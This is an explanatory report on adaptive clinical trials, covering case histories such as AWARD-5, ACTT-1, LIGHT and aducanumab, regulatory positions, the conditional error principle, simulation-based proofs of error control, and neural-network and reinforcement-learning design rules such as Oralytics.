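AWARD-5, which tested the diabetes drug dulaglutide, had a far more elaborate first stage, described in *Adaptive Seamless Phase II/III Trial (AWARD-5)* (Nishiyama, 2015), a set of slides from the drug's maker, Eli Lilly. Patients received one of seven doses of dulaglutide, a placebo or the established drug sitagliptin. An algorithm scored each dose on blood sugar, weight, blood pressure and heart rate, and every two weeks it shifted the odds of assignment towards doses that looked promising. It could choose up to two doses for the second stage once 200 patients had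 joined, and had to decide by the time 400 had.

The first interim analysis took place in November 2008. At the fourteenth, in April 2009, the monitoring committee recommended dropping the 3 mg dose because of concerns about pulse rate and pancreatic enzymes. Two weeks later the algorithm picked 1.5 mg and 0.75 mg, and the committee agreed. The algorithm's score did not include pancreatic enzymes. *A Review of the Dose Justification of Phase 3 Trials* praises the score for weighing benefits and risks objectively but notes that effects left out of an algorithm may also matter.

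Both doses then lowered blood sugar more than sitagliptin did, and the trial supported dulaglutide's approval in Europe and the United States. Four other confirmatory trials used the doses chosen in this one. AACE's *FDA approves additional doses of Trulicity® (dulaglutide)* (2020) reports that FDA approved doses of 3 mg and 4.5 mg in 2020, after another trial found that they lowered blood sugar and weight more than 1.5 mg did. That doesn't mean the committee chose wrongly in 2009, when patients had taken the drug for 11 weeks on average.

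FDA accepted the dose for dulaglutide but not the pooling of the trial's two stages. It told Lilly in January 2008 that only patients from the second stage would count as confirmation, because choosing doses in the first could bias the result. European regulators accepted both stages, with reservations. Yet Nishiyama notes that FDA had accepted pooling the two stages in a COPD trial, evidently the indacaterol trial INHANCE, though FDA did not accept the indacaterol dose.

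A simpler trial, which met fewer difficulties, compared four regimens of propranolol, an old heart drug, with placebo in infants with haemangiomas, benign growths of blood vessels. The interim analysis covered 188 of the eventual 460 infants. The growth had disappeared or nearly disappeared in 63% of those on the longest, highest-dose regimen and 8% of those on placebo, so the committee dropped the other three regimens. The final figures were 60% and 4%. The FDA had suggested an error limit of 0.5%, much stricter than usual, because approval would rest on this one trial.

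### Advice from European regulators

Sponsors in Europe can ask the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for advice on a planned trial, but they don't have to, and the advice binds neither side. Elsäßer, Regnstrom and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive clinical trial designs for European marketing authorization*, searched the agency's advice letters from January 2007 to May 2012 and found 59 on adaptive trials. The regulators accepted 15 designs, accepted 32 on condition that the sponsor address certain concerns, and rejected 12.

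Elsäßer and colleagues looked more closely at the 41 letters from 2009 onwards. The regulators questioned the justification for adapting in 12 letters, the control of false positives in 12, and whether the results would be free from bias in 12, with some overlap. They objected to too many interim analyses in only two. In six, they advised against relying on a single confirmatory trial that was also adaptive, which is a low number given that 44 of all 59 sponsors planned to do so. Many of those trials were in rare diseases, where a second trial may be impossible.

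One of the rejected methods failed because of an ordinary mistake. The sponsor planned to start with three doses of a drug for diabetic kidney disease, drop one at an interim analysis and test the other two. It divided its 5% error limit between those two tests, but this correction was too small because all three doses had had a chance to look good by luck. The sponsor also wanted the committee to name one dose for use in another trial, which would have revealed something about the interim results.

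Regulators had much less trouble with an unplanned change to an ovarian cancer trial. The trial had finished recruiting when another study found that patients on the control drug went about 50% longer than expected before their cancer progressed. The sponsor asked to wait for 375 progression events instead of 254. The sponsor had seen only pooled outcomes, so the regulators saw no threat to the false-positive rate and warned only of a small bias in the estimate.

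In a third case, the regulators preferred a less flexible test to a more flexible one. If the interim results of its cancer trial looked promising, a sponsor wanted to wait for 20% more deaths before the final analysis, for which it proposed the inverse normal method. That method would have given less weight to each later death, so if the survival curves drew together over time, it would have understated the evidence that the benefit was fading. The regulators asked for the standard test as the main analysis, since it can control false positives when a trial is extended only after promising results. They also refused to let the trial stop for success at its first interim analysis, because they would have had too little evidence to weigh benefit against risk.

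### What happened to the 59 trials

In April 2016, Collignon, Koenig and colleagues tried to trace the 59 trials and found 31 (*Adaptive designs in clinical trials*, 2018). Four of these had supported an approval, and two had stopped for lack of benefit under planned rules, 16 and 51 months after enrollment began. The table shows how many of the 31 still had each planned adaptation listed in a public registry.

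| Adaptation | Planned among the 59 | Traced | Still reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the sample size | 43 | 19 | 6 |
| Stop for lack of benefit | 31 | 17 | 7 |
| Stop early for success | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| Choose a dose | 16 | 8 | 6 |

Registries have no field for adaptive features, so some sponsors may have kept an adaptation without mentioning it. Still, the difference between the last two rows fits what regulators say. They want doses chosen carefully, and Collignon and colleagues warn that even overwhelming efficacy may not support approval if data on safety or important subgroups are missing. Regulators object less to stopping for lack of benefit because it spares patients a futile experiment and leads to no approval. Response-adaptive randomization is "generally not encouraged" because chance early results can misdirect later assignments. Regulators accepted it in AWARD-5 because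 the other trials could confirm the result. Rarer adaptations, such as changing the main analysis or the comparison drug midway, did not appear in any traced trial.

Five of the seven traced trials whose designs the regulators had rejected still reported adaptive features, though these may have differed from the original proposals.

The most direct evidence on savings comes from trial sizes, and it is disappointing. In the 21 trials for which Collignon and colleagues had both figures, the actual size was almost always close to the planned size, so these trials don't show that adaptive designs usually enroll a quarter or a third fewer patients. One sponsor did cut its trial from 1,566 patients to 1,202. The sample provides little evidence about early stopping for success, because hardly any of the trials reported using it. An adaptation can also save money without shrinking the trial, as when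 a seamless design spares the sponsor a separate dose-finding trial.

The results also do not show that adapting makes success more likely. Six of the 11 completed trials with reported adaptive features met their main goal, compared with three of the other eight, but these are far too few trials to support a conclusion. Some of the trials counted as failures had not reported whether they succeeded.

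### Savings against a chosen rival

Much of the evidence for large gains comes from simulations in which the sponsor designs both the adaptive trial and the fixed trial it is compared with. In Lilly's simulations, the first stage of AWARD-5 found a dose that met the company's criteria 89% of the time, using 282 patients on average. A fixed trial with 250 patients found one 6% of the time after 12 weeks of treatment, or 12% after 26 weeks. But the fixed trial included only four doses, while the adaptive one included seven. A fixed trial of all seven, analyzed with the same model of how response varies with dose, would have been a fairer comparison, and the gap would probably have been smaller.

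Planning an adaptive trial uses up some of what it saves. Half of the traced trials started within about five months of the regulators' letter, but that figure excludes the work done before the letter, and Collignon and colleagues had no ordinary trials for comparison. A seamless trial removes the gap between its stages, which Lilly counts as a benefit. Collignon and colleagues point out that sponsors use this gap to think, and that a seamless design may require money for both stages upfront.

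EPAD, a European consortium, spent 2015 to 2020 preparing an adaptive platform trial for Alzheimer's disease, with total funding of €59 million, but failed without starting the trial. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, whose author's company was a partner, suggests that 39 partners, some of them competitors, were too many, and that the pandemic and Brexit can't have helped. A count of savings based on published trials would omit EPAD and most of the 28 advice letters that Collignon and colleagues could not match to any trial, whereas the dulaglutide and propranolol trials have whole papers about their designs.

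### FDA's position in 2026

FDA has become more willing to count adaptive data as proof. GBM AGILE, a platform trial for the brain cancer glioblastoma, was originally modeled on I-SPY 2. FDA feared that a separate confirmatory trial might be impossible for a drug that did very well, so the planners added a confirmatory stage. Patients from the earlier stage, in which the odds of being assigned to each treatment shift, also count fully towards approval, which FDA had refused to allow Lilly in 2008. Since 2018 the agency has also run a program that offers sponsors of complex designs extra meetings if they let it publish the designs, though admission to the program doesn't mean that FDA has approved the drug or the trial.

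In January 2026 FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which many of these complex designs use. In June it issued draft guidance on substantial evidence, the legal standard for showing that a drug works. The June draft allows some flexibility on significance thresholds. Neither draft is final, so a sponsor planning a trial now can't be sure how much flexibility it will get.

A looser threshold would reduce the number of patients needed in any trial, including a fixed one. If FDA accepted a 5% chance of a false positive in the invented trial instead of 2.5%, the sponsor would need about 840 patients instead of 1,030, but twice as many useless drugs would pass. Five O'Brien–Fleming looks would reduce the number of patients by more than that on average if the drug is as good as hoped, and would keep the false-positive rate at 2.5%.

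## What happens when a trial departs from its plan?

In March 2020 the statisticians of ACTT-1, an American-led trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir for COVID-19, proposed replacing its primary endpoint about a month after the first patients had joined. A team that can change endpoints can usually pick whichever one the drug improved, but these statisticians could not because they had seen no results. The harm from an unplanned change depends largely on whether the people making it knew nothing about the results, knew something from outside the trial, or knew how the arms compared so far.

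### Changes made before anyone saw results

The original plan for ACTT-1 was to compare patients' condition on day 15, on a scale from normal activity at home to death. As Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025) explain in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*, outside data then suggested that the illness could last longer than expected, so a check on day 15 might miss a real benefit. The new endpoint was patients' time to recovery, tracked over about four weeks. *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19* dates the proposal to 22 March, when 72 patients had enrolled, and the switch took effect in early April.

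Half the patients on remdesivir recovered within 10 days, and half of those on placebo within 15, according to *Remdesivir for patients with Coronavirus disease 2019 pneumonia requiring high oxygen support*. The team had kept the original endpoint as a secondary outcome, and it also favored remdesivir, so changing the endpoint did not create the finding. Neither endpoint could show whether the drug saved lives. *Therapeutic Effectiveness and Safety of Repurposing Drugs for the Treatment of COVID-19* gives a hazard ratio for death of 0.73, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.03, and reports that the much larger Solidarity trial found no reduction in deaths.

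The statistics would have been harder if the monitoring board had already analyzed the old endpoint. Yarahmadi and colleagues simulate a similar trial that stops at the third of five planned analyses because of the old endpoint, and the team then adopts the new one. The Z statistic for the new endpoint is 2.24. The ordinary threshold of 1.96 would be too lenient, because the trial stopped when patients were doing well on a related measure. Treating the new endpoint as if the board had monitored it all along would give a threshold of about 2.4, which is too strict. Their method uses the correlation between the two endpoints to set the threshold at 2.09, which the result exceeds.

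Blinded data can also reveal which patients are taking the drug. *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind* (Posch and Proschan, 2012) gives the example of an investigator who looks at pooled data on deaths, serious illness and the level of the drug in each patient's blood. The blood levels reveal who is taking the drug, so the investigator can choose the endpoint on which those patients did better. A re-randomization test would still be valid, but a significant result would show only that the drug affects at least one of the three measures, which was already known because taking the drug affects its level in the blood. Missing data and patients' adherence to treatment can also provide information about who is taking the drug, since side effects may make more people drop out of one arm.

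### The vaccine analysis that never took place

Pfizer and BioNTech planned the first analysis of their COVID-19 vaccine trial for when 32 participants had caught the disease. Fortune (2020) reported that medical experts disagreed about looking so early. On 9 November 2020, Pfizer (2020) announced that, after discussion with the FDA, it had dropped this analysis and raised the minimum for the first look to 62 cases. By the end of those discussions there were 94 cases, and the monitoring committee analyzed them all. A Pfizer executive said at the time that the company had left samples untested in storage while the talks continued.

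Dropping an early look without knowing the results can't raise the false-positive rate, because it removes one chance to declare success. Efficacy at the first analysis was above 90%, so at most 8 of the 94 cases were in the vaccine group. The final count was 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, according to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020). With an effect this large, the choice between 32 cases and 62 had almost no influence on the conclusion.

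The delay did influence the date of the announcement, which came six days after the US presidential election. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) subpoenaed a former Pfizer executive while investigating whether the company had held back positive results to influence the vote. Aboulenein and Erman report that the former executive says his comments were misinterpreted, and Pfizer's chief executive has said that the timing had nothing to do with politics. The statistical argument cannot settle this dispute, because a delay can be harmless to the error rate and still matter to people outside the trial. A dated record of who knew what, and of who decided to stop testing samples, would be better evidence.

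### A blind change that left a drug in doubt

The PROWESS trial tested drotrecogin alfa, Eli Lilly's drug for severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After 720 patients had enrolled, and before the first interim analysis, Lilly amended the protocol to exclude more patients who were likely to die of other illnesses. The company also changed the placebo and began using a version of the drug made with a new cell line. The trial stopped early for success in 2000. Among the 1,690 treated patients, 24.7% of those on the drug died, compared with 30.8% of those on placebo (p = 0.005).

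The reduction in deaths was roughly 2 percentage points before the amendment and 9 after it. This gap of about 7 points could be chance, because with this many patients it would have to be nearly 9 points to be statistically significant. But the new patients or the new manufacturing process could also have changed the effect, and there was no way to tell from the trial which explanation was right. FDA's advisers split 10 to 10 in October 2001. The agency approved the drug a month later, but only for adults at high risk of death, a group in which the benefit had looked larger.

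A second trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, later enrolled about 1,700 patients with septic shock. Of those on the drug, 26.4% died, compared with 24.2% of those on placebo, and Lilly withdrew the drug in October 2011. The amendment to the first trial probably didn't cause a false positive, since the people who wrote it could not see which arm was ahead. But it in effect left regulators with two small trials in place of the first, testing somewhat different treatments in somewhat different patients, and neither was large enough to be convincing by itself.

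### Changes prompted by outside evidence

Suppose that, halfway through the invented trial, a study of a similar drug finds an improvement of only 6 percentage points. The sponsor thinks its assumption of 10 points was too optimistic and recalculates the trial's size for 6, which raises it from 1,030 patients to about 2,850. If the sponsor has seen no comparison between the trial's own arms, the final test needs no correction, as *Impact of Information Leakage in Platform Trials With Survival Endpoints* (2026) points out. FDA will often accept such changes, and notes that when a serious safety concern appears outside the trial, revising the design may be the only way for a large trial to continue.

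The FDA cites such amendments as one reason to keep interim comparisons from the sponsor. A sponsor that saw a 6-point lead in its own trial's data could amend the trial because of that lead and use the other study as an excuse.

In *Conditional Power and Friends*, Kunzmann, Grayling and colleagues (2020) argue that if the planners chose the best design for their goals and prior beliefs, the trial's own results can never justify an unplanned change in sample size, because the design already includes the best response to every result. The sample size should change only in response to something new, such as outside evidence, a change of goals, or an interim analysis that has to take place at a different time. This is a useful test of a sponsor's reasons for a change, though few real designs are optimal in this sense.

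### Changes made after seeing the results

Some of these changes are unavoidable. Posch and Proschan describe a trial of lung surgery for emphysema in which the investigators stopped enrolling patients with very poor lung function after an interim analysis showed excess deaths among them. Unless a change is needed to protect patients, FDA strongly discourages sponsors from making it before they have met with the agency.

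The LIGHT trial shows what can happen when interim results become public. It enrolled about 8,900 people to test whether naltrexone–bupropion, a weight-loss drug made by Orexigen, caused heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths. Before approving the drug, FDA wanted an early analysis, after a quarter of the planned 378 events, to rule out a doubling of the risk. The trial was then supposed to continue, with the interim results kept confidential, to rule out a smaller increase.

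By the early analysis, 35 events had occurred on the drug and 59 on placebo. These figures spread beyond the small group that needed them for the application, and in March 2015 Orexigen made them public in connection with a patent that claimed a benefit for the heart. More of the next 98 events occurred on the drug (55) than on placebo (43).

| | Drug | Placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of planned events | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
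| Half of planned events | 90 | 102 | 0.88 |
| End of the trial | 119 | 124 | 0.95 |

The investigators ended the trial early, with 243 events, because patients and doctors who believed the drug protected the heart could no longer be expected to behave as they would in a blinded study. The drug's cardiovascular safety remained unresolved. The trial had departed from its plan for confidentiality in a way that no calculation could correct, although nobody had changed the protocol's statistical rules.

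In March 2019, Biogen stopped two trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab for lack of benefit, but the trials later appeared to have succeeded. The trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, had the same design and 3,285 patients in all. Biogen stopped them after a planned interim analysis of data from the 1,748 patients who had had time to complete 18 months by late December 2018. The rule for this analysis used the pooled results of both trials to predict each trial's chance of success.

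By then more patients had finished. When Biogen analyzed everything collected up to the announcement, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 22% less than those on placebo (p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had declined 2% more than those on placebo. Biogen attributed the difference to a 2017 amendment that had allowed more patients to reach the full dose, and said that EMERGE, which had enrolled later, had benefited more from it.

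The stop did not invalidate EMERGE's p-value, because the rule was non-binding. The weakness was in believing EMERGE over ENGAGE. Even if the drug did nothing, at least one of two trials would show a benefit at the one-sided 2.5% level about 5% of the time, and Biogen developed its explanation for ENGAGE's failure after seeing both results. In November 2020, FDA asked its advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. None said yes, ten said no and one was uncertain. FDA still granted accelerated approval in June 2021, because the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would discontinue the drug.

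### The error budget that remains

Statisticians have a method for changing a design after seeing the comparison without raising the false-positive rate. *Clinical trials impacted by the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kunz, Jörgens and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 1995 paper by Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger. *Adaptive Group Sequential Designs for Clinical Trials* (Müller and Schäfer, 2001) applied it to group sequential trials, and *A general statistical principle for changing a design any time* (Müller and Schäfer, 2004) extended it to almost any trial.

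Under the conditional error principle, researchers first calculate the chance that the original test would still end in a false positive, given the results so far and assuming the drug does not work. They can then choose any new design whose chance of a false positive from that point on is no larger.

Take the fixed version of the invented trial, with 1,030 patients, one analysis and a one-sided limit of 2.5%. Halfway through, someone looks at the data and finds Z = 1.5, a lead of about 6.6 percentage points. The final Z will be √0.5 times the halfway Z plus √0.5 times the Z from the remaining patients. If the drug is useless, the second part varies around zero, so the remaining budget is

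1 − Φ((1.96 − √0.5 × 1.5) ÷ √0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.27) ≈ 0.10

The sponsor may now redesign the second half in any way that gives a useless drug no more than a 10% chance of passing. If the true improvement is 6.6 points, the original second half has about a 60% chance of success. The sponsor could raise this to 90% by enrolling about 730 new patients per arm, instead of 258, and requiring a Z of at least 1.27 from those patients alone. The sponsor could also split the 10% between two further analyses.

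The budget depends heavily on the results so far.

| Z at halfway | Lead in points | Remaining budget | Z needed from the new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 2.77 |
| 1.0 | 4.4 | 3.8% | 1.77 |
| 1.5 | 6.6 | 10% | 1.27 |
| 2.0 | 8.8 | 22% | 0.77 |
| 2.5 | 11.0 | 39% | 0.27 |

A budget of 39% is high, but useless drugs rarely reach Z = 2.5 halfway. The budgets average exactly 2.5% across all the halfway results a useless drug could produce. Whoever changes the design can therefore look at the data first without pushing the overall false-positive rate above 2.5%, as long as the new design stays within the budget for the result they saw.

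In this example the inverse normal combination test with equal weights would require the same Z from the new patients. But a combination test has to be in the protocol, whereas any precise original test already implies a conditional error. *Efficient adaptive designs for clinical trials of interventions for COVID-19* (2020) points out that the conditional error principle works even if the planners never intended an interim analysis.

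It can also handle larger changes. Burnett, König and Jaki (2020), in *Adding experimental treatment arms to Multi-Arm Multi-Stage platform trials in progress*, use it to add a treatment that the trial's plan did not include. *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multi Arm, Multiple Endpoint, Two Stage Design* (2025) covers trials with several arms and endpoints, where the new test of each combination of hypotheses must stay within its own budget.

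### What the budget does not protect

Müller and Schäfer's list of permitted changes includes the outcome measure, and the principle is easiest to misuse there. Suppose a drug relieves symptoms but has no effect on survival. The trial's endpoint is symptoms, and halfway through, Z is 2.5, so the budget is 39%. If the sponsor now switches to survival and tests it in the new patients at the 39% level, the trial has a 39% chance of wrongly concluding that the drug improves survival. This is consistent with the principle's guarantee, which covers only drugs that affect neither outcome. A significant result means that the drug improves symptoms or survival, so it would not support a claim on the label that the drug improves survival.

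The same thing happens if a trial begins with all patients and continues only with those who carry a genetic marker. To make a claim about the marker group alone, the sponsor needs a separate test of that group, with its own limit on the chance of a false positive, based on that group's first-stage results.

The calculation also requires a definite original design. If the protocol doesn't specify which test the sponsor will use, or how it will handle patients who drop out, different readings of the plan give different budgets, and a sponsor who has seen the results can choose the largest. The budget must also account for all the data the sponsor had seen when it made the change. A sponsor who looked at the data when Z was 0.5, but claims to have looked only later, when Z was 1.5, has no valid budget.

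The principle is also a poor substitute for planning. Kunzmann and colleagues start from a fixed trial of 79 patients with 80% expected power. They then analyze the results from the first 26 patients and, if necessary, resize the trial to restore an 80% chance of success. They use the conditional error to control the false-positive rate, and stop the trial if it would need more than 160 patients. The average size falls to about 50, but power falls to 72%. A two-stage design planned from the start keeps the 80% power with an average of 56 patients.

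### How departures come to light

Outsiders can most easily find changes to a trial in a registry that keeps every version of its entry. ACTT-1's registry history shows that the scale for the original endpoint gained a category on 20 March 2020, two days before the statisticians proposed a different endpoint. A protocol's list of amendments usually gives more detail about the reasons for changes. When Pfizer announced its results, it posted its revised protocol online and disclosed that it had also added secondary endpoints with FDA's approval. Neither kind of record shows what the people who made a change had seen, so checking whether they were blind also requires the log of who had access to the results.

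The 2020 CONSORT extension, a reporting guideline for adaptive trials, calls for authors to describe the adaptations they planned and the decisions they made at each interim analysis, and to list important unplanned changes separately, with reasons. The separation matters because authors could easily excuse an improvised change as part of the adaptive design, and readers who expect the design to change may not notice.

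Published reports of ordinary trials have often omitted such changes. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared 102 Danish trials with the protocols that ethics committees had approved. In 62% of them, at least one primary outcome had been changed, added or left out. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues found discrepancies in 46 of 147 properly registered trials. They could judge the effect in 23 of these, and in 19 it favored a significant result.

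Some of those changes may have had good reasons, like ACTT-1's, but readers can't tell which if the paper doesn't mention the changes. In a project called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials as they appeared in five leading medical journals and sent the editors letters correcting the 58 that had misreported their outcomes. The journals published 23 of the letters.

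## Can a learned design rule be approved on the strength of simulations?

A sponsor could pre-specify an adaptation rule by attaching a trained neural network to the protocol. The rule would be fixed, since the same results would always lead to the same change. But nobody could tell from the network's weights how often an ineffective drug would pass the trial. The obvious way to find out is to run the network through many simulated trials. Regulators already judge complicated designs this way, though they are wary of relying on simulations.

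### How regulators use simulated trials

To simulate the invented trial, a computer gives both arms the same recovery rate, say 40%, draws random outcomes for up to 1,030 imaginary patients, and applies the halfway rule and the final test. It repeats this many times and counts how often the useless drug succeeds. FDA's E20 draft suggests 100,000 or more repetitions per scenario for estimating the false-positive rate. If the true rate is 2.5%, the standard error of the estimate is then

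√(0.025 × 0.975 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.0005

or 0.05 percentage points. With 1,000 repetitions it would be 0.5 points, too large to distinguish an error rate of 2.5% from one of 3%.

ICH also asks for the design's power, expected size and duration, the bias of its estimates, and how often its confidence intervals contain the true effect. The sponsor has to compare these figures with those of a well-understood benchmark, such as a fixed or group sequential trial. If the sponsor wrote its own software, it submits the code and the seed (the number that starts the random number generator) so that a regulator can reproduce the results.

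Choosing which scenarios to simulate is harder. If a drug has no benefit, both arms have the same recovery rate, but that rate might be 30%, 40% or 62%. FDA's 2019 guidance defines the type I error probability as the highest false-positive rate across all such scenarios. Simulating 100,000 trials at a recovery rate of 40% reduces the chance error in the estimate for 40% but gives no direct information about 41%. ICH therefore expects a grid of scenarios that covers every plausible rate, and an argument that the gaps between the points are small enough. It concedes that nobody can simulate every scenario in which the drug has no benefit, "even in the simplest trial designs", and asks for extra justification when a design's error rate is estimated by simulation.

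This gap explains some of the distrust. *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (Yang, Thompson and Sklar, 2022) cites a 2009 panel discussion that repeated the view that simulation cannot prove type I error control. It also notes that the FDA asked for more simulations or scenarios in three of the five case studies in a 2021 progress report on its program for complex designs.

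### From simulated points to a whole region

Yang and colleagues found a way to turn simulations into a proof, provided that the model of patients' outcomes is right. If a small change in the recovery rate hardly alters the probability of any set of outcomes, it can't greatly alter the probability of a false positive either. For data that follow a normal curve, their limit works out to

error at a nearby point ≤ exp[−(√(−ln a) − v ÷ √2)²]

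The error rate at the simulated point is a, and v is the distance to the nearby point in standard errors. In one example, the error rate is about 1.4% at the simulated point. A quarter of a standard error away, the limit on the error rate is 2.73% and the true rate is 2.5%.

The limit holds for any test and any adaptation rule, including a neural network, because it depends only on how outcomes arise. This generality requires simulations on a very fine grid of recovery rates, because the limit rises quickly away from each simulated rate. Suppose simulation had established an error rate of exactly 2.5% in the invented trial at a recovery rate of 40%. The limit would be about 2.54% at a recovery rate of 40.01%, 3.0% at 40.1% and 12% at 41%, although the true error rate would barely change.

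Every additional unknown rate multiplies the number of points to simulate. An FDA official suggested a test case with three treatments, a control arm, up to 800 patients and interim analyses that could drop treatments. Yang and colleagues covered every combination of the four recovery rates between 27% and 73%. A uniformly fine grid would have divided this region into 281 trillion pieces. They used small pieces only where the error rate was high, which reduced the number to 38.6 million. The 960 billion simulated trials took five days on one graphics processor. They then set the final threshold to guarantee an error rate of at most 2.5%. The actual worst rate was probably about 2.3%, so the guarantee was only slightly conservative.

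In the worst scenario, which was unexpected, the control and two of the treatments had recovery rates of about 62%, while the third treatment's was only 27%. The bad treatment made the arms look less alike, so the Bayesian model pooled less information across them, which apparently gave chance results on the other two treatments more weight. A sponsor who simulated only four equal arms would have missed this. Another design tested one treatment in four groups of patients. Its error rate was well controlled when the treatment worked in none of the groups, but for some other combinations the limit on the error rate was as high as 60%.

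The guarantee applies only inside the region. If the third treatment's recovery rate falls below 27%, the error rate in the first design can reach about 3.1%. The calculation also assumes that each arm's recovery rate stays constant. If better hospital care raised recovery from 30% to 50% during the trial, the guarantee would not apply, even though both rates are inside the region. A sponsor could add the trend to the model as another unknown, but this would require many more simulations.

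### Design rules trained in a simulator

Yang and colleagues speculate that neural networks could be used to set the odds of assignment to each treatment or to determine when a trial stops. Researchers already train networks to plan experiments, though mostly outside confirmatory trials. In 2021, Foster and colleagues introduced an influential method called Deep Adaptive Design. It aims to maximize the expected information gain, which is how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty on average.

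Suppose two theories about a drug's dose are equally plausible. Both predict that 30% of patients will respond to a medium dose, so giving a patient that dose can't help decide between them. At a high dose, one theory predicts that 20% will respond and the other 80%. One patient's result at the high dose would provide an expected 0.28 bits of information, approximately, where one bit would settle which theory is right.

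Older methods recalculate the gain after every result and pick the best next experiment. Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, explain that this is slow and also shortsighted, because it ignores how one experiment can prepare for later ones. Backward induction solves that problem exactly for small trials. Deep Adaptive Design looks for an approximate solution to larger problems by doing the computing in advance:

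1. The computer draws a possible truth from the prior and simulates a whole series of experiments on it, with the network choosing each one.
2. It scores the series by how much better that truth explains the results than alternatives drawn from the same prior.
3. It adjusts the network's weights to raise the average score, and repeats the process with new draws.

The trained network takes the results so far and returns the next experiment. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) applied the method to four simulated systems, including one in which the network controlled the rate of a drug infusion. The method did better than fixed plans and than recalculating the plan at each step. In one comparison, measurements were 10 milliseconds apart, and recalculation could take longer than that, up to 13 milliseconds, while the network took 24 microseconds. Training the network had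 taken hours on a supercomputer.

A trial usually assigns one of a few arms or doses, rather than a continuous quantity such as an infusion rate. *Active Inference with People* (2026) notes that the gradient-based training in Deep Adaptive Design may have difficulty with such discrete choices. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a reward, can handle them. The reward can be information, or a trial's designers could use the number of patients who recover.

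### When the simulator is wrong

Suppose the medium dose in the example is actually the best and 60% of patients respond to it, which neither theory allows. Training on the two theories would not teach a network to test that dose, so the trial may never show how well it works. Simulations would not expose the mistake, because they would draw their simulated patients from the same two theories. Hedman and colleagues call this a double reliance on the model, which both generates the training data and determines how much information each experiment seems to provide.

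Their remedy is to pause during the experiment, update the model with the real results, and retrain the network for the remaining experiments. They report that this leads to better decisions than a frozen network and is more robust to data unlike the training data. But the update still only works within the original model. In the dose example, it would shift belief between the two theories without adding a third.

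*Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (Barlas and Salako, 2025) tested networks on two problems in which the statistical model was changed after training. How well the networks performed depended on the training method, and the better methods used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, or ensembles of several networks. The changed models were related to the original one, so these tests give little evidence about a completely different kind of error.

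Others change the goal of the design. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses experiments on the assumption that reality departs unfavorably from the model, and warns that accurate simulators "remain the exception rather than the rule". *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) finds that experiments should also resemble the cases to which the conclusions will apply, and should not magnify the model's errors. Handling a wrong model is still not routine, and *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* lists it among the problems it does not address. A regulator could at least test a sponsor's network on simulators that the developers had not used to train it.

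### A learning algorithm in a toothbrush trial

Learning algorithms have already made decisions in registered trials of phone apps. HeartSteps used one to time prompts that encouraged physical activity. The designers of Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, adopted the same kind of linear model of how people respond. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang et al., 2024) describes the main Oralytics trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient received a toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt before the patient's usual brushing time.

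The trial had funding from the US National Institutes of Health, whose policy required the team to register the intervention in advance, including the algorithm. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes how the team prepared with data from an earlier study of 32 people over 28 days. The team then ran a pilot with ten participants. For the main trial it fixed these features:

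- The inputs were the time of day, the patient's recent brushing, the number of recent prompts, and whether the patient had opened the app the day before.
- The reward was the quality of brushing, minus a penalty for prompts likely to make later ones less effective.
- The algorithm updated its estimates every Sunday, using data from all the patients so far.
- The odds of sending a prompt came from a smoothed version of Thompson's rule, with a floor above 0 and a ceiling below 1.

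The odds themselves were not fixed. They changed as the algorithm learned, and the team planned to leave it alone while it did so.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes three grades of fault that the team watched for. A red fault, such as sending far too many prompts or failing to save data, threatened the patients or the trial's scientific value. A yellow fault prevented the algorithm from learning or personalizing, and a green fault only had to be recorded for the later analysis. Red and yellow faults triggered an immediate email to the engineers. Staff also checked every day how many prompts each patient had received.

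By spring 2024 the algorithm had caused no red faults. One yellow fault occurred when more patients joined and the software exceeded its limit on data requests per minute. Staff also noticed that only a small fraction of patients had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm had worked, but the program that passed its decisions to the phones had not waited long enough to receive them and had sent out blank schedules. The team classed this as green, which makes sense if the categories cover only the algorithm's own faults, but the affected patients still missed part of their treatment.

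The team had written three fallbacks in advance. Every morning the software produced a schedule for the next 70 days, so a phone that missed an update could follow the previous one. If the software couldn't build a schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. If new data were missing or garbled, the algorithm stored them but did not learn from them. All three came into use between October 2023 and February 2024. The whole service failed twice for two days, affecting 23 patients in November and 24 in January. Their phones continued with the old schedules. Without these fallbacks, the engineers would have had to improvise changes to a registered treatment.

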